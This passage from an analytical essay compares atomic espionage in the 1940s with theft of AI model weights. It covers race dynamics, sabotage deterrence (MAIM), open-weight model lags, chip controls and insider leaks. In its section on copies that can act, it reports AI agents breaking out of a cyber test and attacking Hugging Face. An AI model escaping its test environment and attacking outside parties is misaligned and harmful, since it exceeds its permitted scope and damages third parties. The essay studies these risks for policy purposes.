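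Isolating everyone would probably drive good engineers to other employers. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that only the small groups working directly with the weights of the most advanced models would need the strictest rules. This compromise is sensible for weights, but it would do less to protect methods, which are what the Los Alamos spies passed on.

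A more recent agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), warns of spies who get hired as well as existing employees who start spying. It describes applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs, and suggests extending security clearances, or something similar, to AI companies. It also cites Linwei Ding's conviction as a case of theft for China's benefit, but a judge threw out the espionage counts a month after the agenda came out in July 2026.

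Secrecy can itself do harm. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied attempts to control the atomic bomb between 1944 and 1951. They concluded that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in governing a powerful technology, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Secrecy harmed American war planning, for example, because the planners often did not know how many bombs the country had.

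### Does spying make a race more dangerous?

Some writers on AI safety think spying would raise the risk of disaster no matter who did it. They argue that it narrows the gap between competitors and makes them more hostile, both of which tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

The reasoning comes from a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In a simple version, there are two teams, and each knows how strong the other is. The leader spends a share s of its effort on safety, and s is also assumed to be its chance of avoiding a disaster. Its lead, D, is the share it could spend on safety and still finish level with a rival that spent nothing. The enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0 if neither minds who wins to 1 if each thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

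The rival can overtake by cutting its own safety share to just below s − D, which gives it about that chance of a good result. If it stays behind, the result is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Overtaking is better when e × s is greater than D, so the most careful the leader can be without losing the race is

s = D / e,

or 1 if D is greater than e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can spend 0.8 of its effort on safety, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If theft halves the lead, the chance rises to 60 per cent. If the discovery of the theft also raises enmity to 0.8, it rises to 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why both effects matter.

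Critics reply that a lead can make a developer careful only if the developer knows it is ahead. If secrecy were perfect and there were no spies, a cautious developer would have to assume that its rivals were just as advanced, and would spend as little on safety as it dared.

The wartime race against Germany supports them. The British and Americans started their projects because they feared a German bomb, but Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying on the German project until after D-Day. The Germans did not try an efficient reactor layout until February 1945. The Americans had a huge lead but did not know it, so it gave them no reason to slow down. After the war they overestimated their lead and expected their monopoly to last until about 1953. In both periods, American policy was based on the lead officials believed they had.

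A project can hide its techniques and still let rivals know roughly what it has achieved. AI companies already publish test results for many of the models they release, so a competitor can estimate how far ahead or behind it is without stealing anything. Unreleased models are harder to judge, because a company could hide its best one or exaggerate what it can do.

The claim about enmity is harder to support from the atomic case. The exposure of Nunn May in 1946 may have made international control of the bomb less likely, but the Baruch Plan would probably have failed anyway. Sceptics say that governments expect to be spied on, even by allies, and that the value of the prize causes most of the hostility. That may be true of routine spying, but an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post can still do damage. Fuchs was such a spy, and his arrest did its clearest diplomatic harm to atomic talks between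 two allies, Britain and the United States.

### Would a rival that could not steal attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the problem to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Some Americans want their country to race China to build it. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that these are reasons not to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed enemy. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

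The United States therefore faces a dilemma. If spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the United States gains little from racing. If they cannot, China faces permanent defeat and may attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though in the older usage it would be preventive.

They see three ways out and think none would work. If China did not realise what was at stake, there would be no race to win. The United States might try to hide its progress, but the data centres and their power use would be hard to conceal. If China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

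The atomic leak is a minor part of this argument, cited as proof that even the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets. The dilemma itself can also be tested against the years of the American nuclear monopoly.

The claim that a thief keeps pace with the leader overstates what espionage had done for the Soviet Union by 1949. It probably saved the Soviets a year or two, cutting the American lead from five or six years to four, a reduction of between a fifth and a third. The Soviet Union was still far from parity in 1949.

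The claim about attack fits even less well. Stalin was behind for four years and did not attack the United States. The people who wanted a war to stop the other side from getting the bomb were in the leading countries. This fits the ordinary logic of preventive war, since Stalin expected to catch up and could wait, while the Americans were about to lose their advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, however, the state that is behind expects to grow weaker, because a completed superintelligence would end the contest for good. Which side is more likely to attack therefore depends on whether the one behind thinks it can still catch up.

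If so, a leak could make the side that is behind less likely to attack, since stolen work gives it a reason to wait. The spies' reports may have had this effect on Stalin, but he had other reasons to avoid war. He also had no means of destroying the American bomb factories.

The assumption that AI could overcome a nuclear-armed enemy is also disputed. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued against it (Rodriguez, 2026). Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to stake American cities on that claim. General Anderson's 1950 boast about the Soviet atomic sites had the same weakness. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden jump in AI could change the calculation.

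Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should agree not to build superintelligence. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which contradicts their explanation and is probably a mistake.) If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so inspection would not have to be perfect.

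That threshold depends on their assumption that a country would gain little by racing alone. If it gained 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of the other. The two sides in the example are also equals, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were not when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expected rivals to interfere with each other's projects, but they wanted to use that threat as a deterrent. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that no great power would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A threatened government would probably sabotage the project first, by secretly spoiling the training of a model or by damaging the data centre. If every government knew this, none would dare to seek such dominance.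 The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the paper in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. It borrows the idea that both sides are safer when both are vulnerable. But nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage under MAIM prevents a rival from finishing its AI. The nearest equivalent in the 1940s would have been an American threat to bomb the Soviet reactors.

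Such a threat requires good intelligence, so MAIM needs spies even though they may also steal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the plan assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise identifies a key assumption, that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect and stop in time. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection, but they mostly discuss data centres, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the model inside is.

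The CIA had a similar problem, since it knew about the Soviet project but expected the bomb almost four years later than it came. Under MAIM, a state that made an error of that size would sabotage its rival's project too late.

Three analysts at RAND raised other doubts in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of them followed up with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which calls MAIM useful and thought-provoking but says its basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

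The atomic evidence mostly supports the critics. Washington never made such a threat during its monopoly, partly because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in reply. The Allies did repeatedly sabotage the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German atomic project, but they were already at war with Germany, so they didn't risk starting one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of this criticism by arguing, fairly, that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so it would be better to agree on limits. But an unreliable threat can still be dangerous, because a government might carry it out after misreading what its rival was doing.

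### What is the nuclear comparison used for?

The leak is a small part of the literature that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Spying comes up mainly in Ord's work, in the group on early development. Many of the later works are about inspection and regulation instead.

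Hatz argues that much of the value of comparing AI to the bomb does not depend on the two being alike. She is replying to critics, who often say they are too different for the comparison to help. Writers can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and adapt them to describe a different kind of competition. One model she describes, by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, combines ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races. In the model, spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

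Nuclear history can also show which policies would not work for AI, and Hatz counts this as a useful lesson. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but others have explained why software would be harder to inspect than uranium. Old proposals such as the Baruch Plan also make it easier to discuss radical proposals now, because governments once took the old ones seriously.

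This is a good defence of studying the comparison. For example, comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence makes it clear that MAIM depends on attacking first. But the review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without making recommendations for AI. Most of the writers she counted had therefore already found it useful.

One of the lessons in her review even suggests that a leak might help. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If so, a theft that helps a weaker power catch up could bring an agreement closer. But governments signed the treaty in 1968, nearly nineteen years after the first Soviet test, so the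 year or two that the spies saved the Soviets probably made little difference to it.

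## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

A leaked AI model would give a rival something very different from what Fuchs and Hall gave Moscow. The atomic leak probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two and made the early 1950s somewhat more dangerous. Some differences between bombs and models suggest that an AI leak would be worse, and others suggest it would matter less.

### A finished product that needs chips

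The Soviet Union could not use the spies' drawings until it had made plutonium, which was the expensive part. Model weights are closer to a finished bomb, because the developer has already paid for the training. A thief can also reuse the weights and run as many copies at once as its chips allow.

Many possible thieves have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, a commentary from Spyglass, reports that another Chinese company, Moonshot, had to halt subscriptions to its Kimi model in 2026 because of demand. Moonshot may have been short of chips, though Spyglass does not say so.

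Stolen methods are more like the spies' drawings, because the rival must still train its own model, though that can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still needed the experiments despite whatever they had learned from others. Soviet scientists also repeated work that the spies had already described to them.

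A thief with plenty of chips would therefore gain more from stolen weights than Moscow did from the bomb design, and in days or weeks instead of years. A thief with few chips could still use the model at once, but only on a small scale.

### How long is a stolen model worth having?

The Soviet Union had detailed information about the implosion bomb by October 1945. It tested a copy almost four years later and was still stockpiling that type in 1951. The design stayed useful because a bomb that can destroy a city is still a threat even when better bombs exist.

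The best AI model does not stay the best for long. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models then took the lead up to June 2026, usually for about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days. At that rate, there would have been nearly 30 new leaders between October 1945 and the first Soviet atomic test. Counting every new leader makes the competition look faster than it was, because some improvements were very small and some models replaced leaders from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini.

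The thief must also compare the stolen model with what it could download for free. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models and keep those of closed models private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher, rather than just not be clearly worse. Even six months may be too short an estimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

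Other comparisons give somewhat different gaps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* includes a later cyber comparison from October.

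| Comparison | Period or model | Average or estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the best models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| The same | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
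| Chinese behind American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Chinese AI developers have been only seven months behind American ones on average, so stealing a model could usually save them no more than that, whereas atomic espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Repeated thefts would not necessarily help much either. If a thief copies the best model every k months and needs d months to get each copy running, the model it is using will on average be

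d + k/2

months old. With a theft every six months and one month of preparation, that comes to four months, which is no better than using the best free model. To do better, the thief would have to steal more often or take models before their release. A spy who stays in place for years is therefore worth much more than a single break-in. Fuchs also reported for years, but Moscow could have used one good description of the implosion bomb for most of that time.

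These short lifetimes measure how long a model gives an advantage over other developers, but it can still do harm after that. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Leads in AI may also grow longer. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and that it could widen if the leaders use their own models to speed up research. A theft would then save the thief more time, and the atomic comparison would fit better. For now, a single AI theft would probably change the balance between rivals for much less time than the theft of the bomb design did.

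### Would a stolen model deter anyone?

The 1949 test showed that the Soviet Union could build a working atomic bomb. A government facing even one such bomb has to consider that it could lose a city. The Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs in October 1950, but supporters of China's entry into the Korean War could still argue that these would restrain the Americans.

AI ability has no dividing line as clear as the one between having the bomb and not having it. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A war planner could not tell from that gap which side would win a crisis, or whether closing it would make anyone more careful.

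Some abilities do improve suddenly. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet in cyber ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A government with a stolen copy of such a model might threaten a rival's banks or power grid. But cyberattacks are hard to use as threats, because a government that proves it has found a weakness also helps its rival to repair it. The Soviet atomic test did not have this drawback, because although American scientists learned a good deal from the debris, none of it made American cities easier to defend.

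A copied model could still help a weaker country find and repair flaws in its own software, which might make a stronger rival less confident about attacking. But the rival would fear this much less than the possible loss of a city. Hall and Greenglass's argument that two nuclear powers would restrain each other therefore applies only weakly to a stolen model. An AI leak could have most of the risks of the atomic leak but less of its possible benefit.

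### A theft without debris

American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet bomb within a week, so Moscow could not hide the result of its spying.

A developer may never find out that its model was stolen if the thief runs the copy only on its own computers. Test scores can show how good a rival's new model is, but not whether the rival developed it independently, distilled it or stole it. A government might therefore count on a lead it has already lost, or suspect theft when a rival's own engineers have made fast progress.

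Soviet officials exploited similar uncertainty before 1949. Gordin quotes Molotov, who said in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb "has long ceased to be a secret". The Soviet test almost two years later settled whether the Soviet Union had a working bomb, but no single event would settle a comparable claim about AI.

A model that nobody knows about also cannot deter anyone. The thief could reveal what the model can do, but that might expose the theft and ruin its chance of stealing the next one. Secrecy therefore makes an AI leak less likely to restrain the leader and more likely to cause a miscalculation.

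### Companies that compete and companies that publish

Before August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its president decided how to use them. Today several companies have models close to the best, and Hatz counts private industry's large role among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. Epoch AI reports that every model that has led its index since 2023 was American, so the United States has had a lead, but no single owner has had a monopoly. The American government can turn that lead into military power only if companies cooperate or it compels them. A leak might therefore take away less military advantage than the Soviet bomb did.

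Some developers also publish their weights. The nearest atomic precedent is the Smyth Report, which described the American project in 1945 but left out implosion. Publishing weights gives away much more, because anyone with enough chips can run the model. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

Many developers who publish weights are Chinese. According to Spyglass, the American government was reportedly debating in July 2026 whether to restrict access to these developers' models. Restrictions might keep American companies from using the models but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The White House has a voluntary system for checking some closed models for cyber risks, but it does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

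The more developers publish, the less a thief gains from stealing a model that is already on sale. The most serious thefts would be of unreleased models or models with an ability that no free model has. But publication makes it harder to control what a rival can do, even if nobody steals anything.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union could not have answered an American attack in 1948 with nuclear weapons, but today the United States and China both have them. An attack on a Chinese data centre could lead to a nuclear war even if the Chinese AI project had produced nothing dangerous.

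The leader therefore has less reason to start a preventive war than the United States had in 1948, but any such war could be far worse. These changes have opposing effects in the break-even formula for the atomic leak, h = d / (k × T). The threshold h was 1 per cent a year with invented inputs of a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a smaller war (d), a preventive war ten times as harmful as the smaller one (k), and one year of monopoly removed (T). If an AI leak removed only four months of a lead, the threshold would rise to 3 per cent. If the preventive war were also a hundred times as harmful as the smaller war, the threshold would fall to 0.3 per cent. But the actual chance of a preventive war would probably be lower too, because both sides already fear nuclear retaliation.

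The argument changes if AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. The first lets a country dominate others, perhaps by disabling their power grids and other infrastructure, but leaves them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second removes that ability by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences work. This would bring back something like the American position before 1949, except that the weaker side, unlike the Soviet Union then, would already have nuclear weapons. It might be tempted to use them or attack the AI project while it still could.

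A theft might then make the world safer by preventing one country from gaining a decisive advantage. This is the strongest case for comparing an AI leak with the early Soviet bomb, but it depends on an ability that no AI model is known to have. As long as nuclear retaliation remains possible, a rival can make the leader cautious without a stolen model.

### A copy that can act

A bomb design does nothing unless people build and use the bomb, but an AI model can act through a computer and may go beyond its instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says about 700 agents took part.

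A stolen copy would therefore give the thief a possible source of accidents as well as a useful tool, especially if the thief removed its safeguards or did not understand its faults. Suppose each organisation running a model independently has a chance a of a serious accident in a given year. With n organisations, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a is 2 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent with one organisation and about 6 per cent with three. The 2 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the organisations' risks are independent, which would not be fully true of copies of one model because they would share its faults. Without the theft, the thief might have run a risky model of its own. The stolen model might even be safer than that one, if the developer had trained it carefully and the thief kept the safeguards.

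Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if one country loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. Soviet bombs could also have gone off by accident, but having the design could not by itself have caused an explosion. Copies of a model can also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack. A critic it quotes thinks this benefit is overstated, because attackers can change their methods faster than a hospital can improve its defences. On balance, the risk of accidents makes an AI leak more dangerous than the theft of a bomb design, especially if the thief is in a hurry.

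### Chips and uranium

The spies could not send Moscow the uranium it needed, and the American attempt to control the ore slowed the Soviet project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare today's AI chips to that uranium. They recommend tracking the chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. The same reasoning applies to larger rivals, because stolen weights have limited use without chips, and extra chips are more useful to a country that has also obtained a good model.

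Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium ore was. Prospectors found uranium in many countries once governments wanted it, whereas only a few places can make advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. But once chips have left the factory, they are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. People can also rent them over the internet without moving them across a border.

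Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, much as the implosion design made scarce plutonium go further. If a leader has G times as much computing power as a rival, new methods make the leader's computing power go a times as far and the rival's b times as far, the effective gap is

G × a / b.

Epoch AI suggests that distillation could make a weaker company's computing power several times as effective. If it became four times as effective and the leader gained nothing, a tenfold gap in effective computing power would shrink to two and a half. If both companies gained equally, as they might from a published research paper, the gap would stay tenfold.

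Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival at the frontier, but they do little to stop last year's abilities from spreading.

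A government can also guard the chips while developers give away the weights. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports that open-weight models soon became prominent as Chinese developers hurried to release their own models. Once a model's weights are published, access to chips is almost the only thing left to control. As with atomic weapons, guarding information and guarding materials work best together. But chip controls will probably need to be revised more often than uranium controls were.

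### Insiders and mistaken estimates

Most of the atomic spies acted from conviction, and Hall said he wanted to prevent an American monopoly. People inside AI companies could come to a similar view about their employers or governments. Hendrycks and colleagues list "ideological leaks" among the security problems that have no purely technical solution. An ideological leaker might not need a foreign spy service, because anyone who can copy a model's weights can put them online.

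So far, there is little direct evidence of people stealing AI secrets out of political belief. Linwei Ding, the best-documented thief, was starting his own company while he copied Google's files, so ambition explains his conduct better than belief does. The atomic cases are still a good reason to take the risk seriously, because background checks that look for debt or foreign contacts could easily have missed someone like Hall.

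Governments are also still likely to misjudge their rivals. According to Gordin, American forecasters often did not say what they meant by "having a bomb". They could have meant a working reactor, a first test or a large stockpile, so people who all said "five years" were not necessarily predicting the same thing. Some also had interests at stake. The US Air Force, which would drop the bombs, preferred an early date, while the US Navy, which feared becoming less important, preferred a late one.

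Estimates of AI leads have the same weakness. The gaps measured in 2026 range from four to seven months depending on the test, and no test directly measures which country could use AI better in a war. Companies, rather than the Army, now keep many of the secrets, and they may gain from exaggerating or playing down a rival's progress. The CIA's forecast date for the Soviet bomb was almost four years too late, but with AI an error of only four months could be as large as the whole lead of closed models over open-weight ones.

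The table shows how each difference changes what the atomic case suggests about an AI leak.

| Difference | Atomic bomb, 1945–50 | AI model, late 2026 | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaks | A design; the thief must still make plutonium | Finished weights; the thief needs chips to run them | More serious and much faster if the thief has chips |
| Lifetime | Several years | Usually months | One theft matters less; a spy who stays in place matters more |
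| Threshold | One tested bomb changes a rival's calculations | Ability grows by degrees | Less likely to deter the leader |
| Visibility | A test leaves debris | A copy may leave no sign | Miscalculation is more likely |
| Owners | One government | Several companies, some of which publish weights | Stealing a released model matters less; control is harder |
| Setting | No nuclear reply to an attack in 1948 | The main rivals have nuclear weapons | Preventive war is less likely but could be far worse |
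| Behaviour | A design cannot act | A model can act outside its instructions | More dangerous, because accident risk spreads too |
| Materials | Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb needs | The chips needed for a given ability keep falling | Guarding materials still helps, but for less time |
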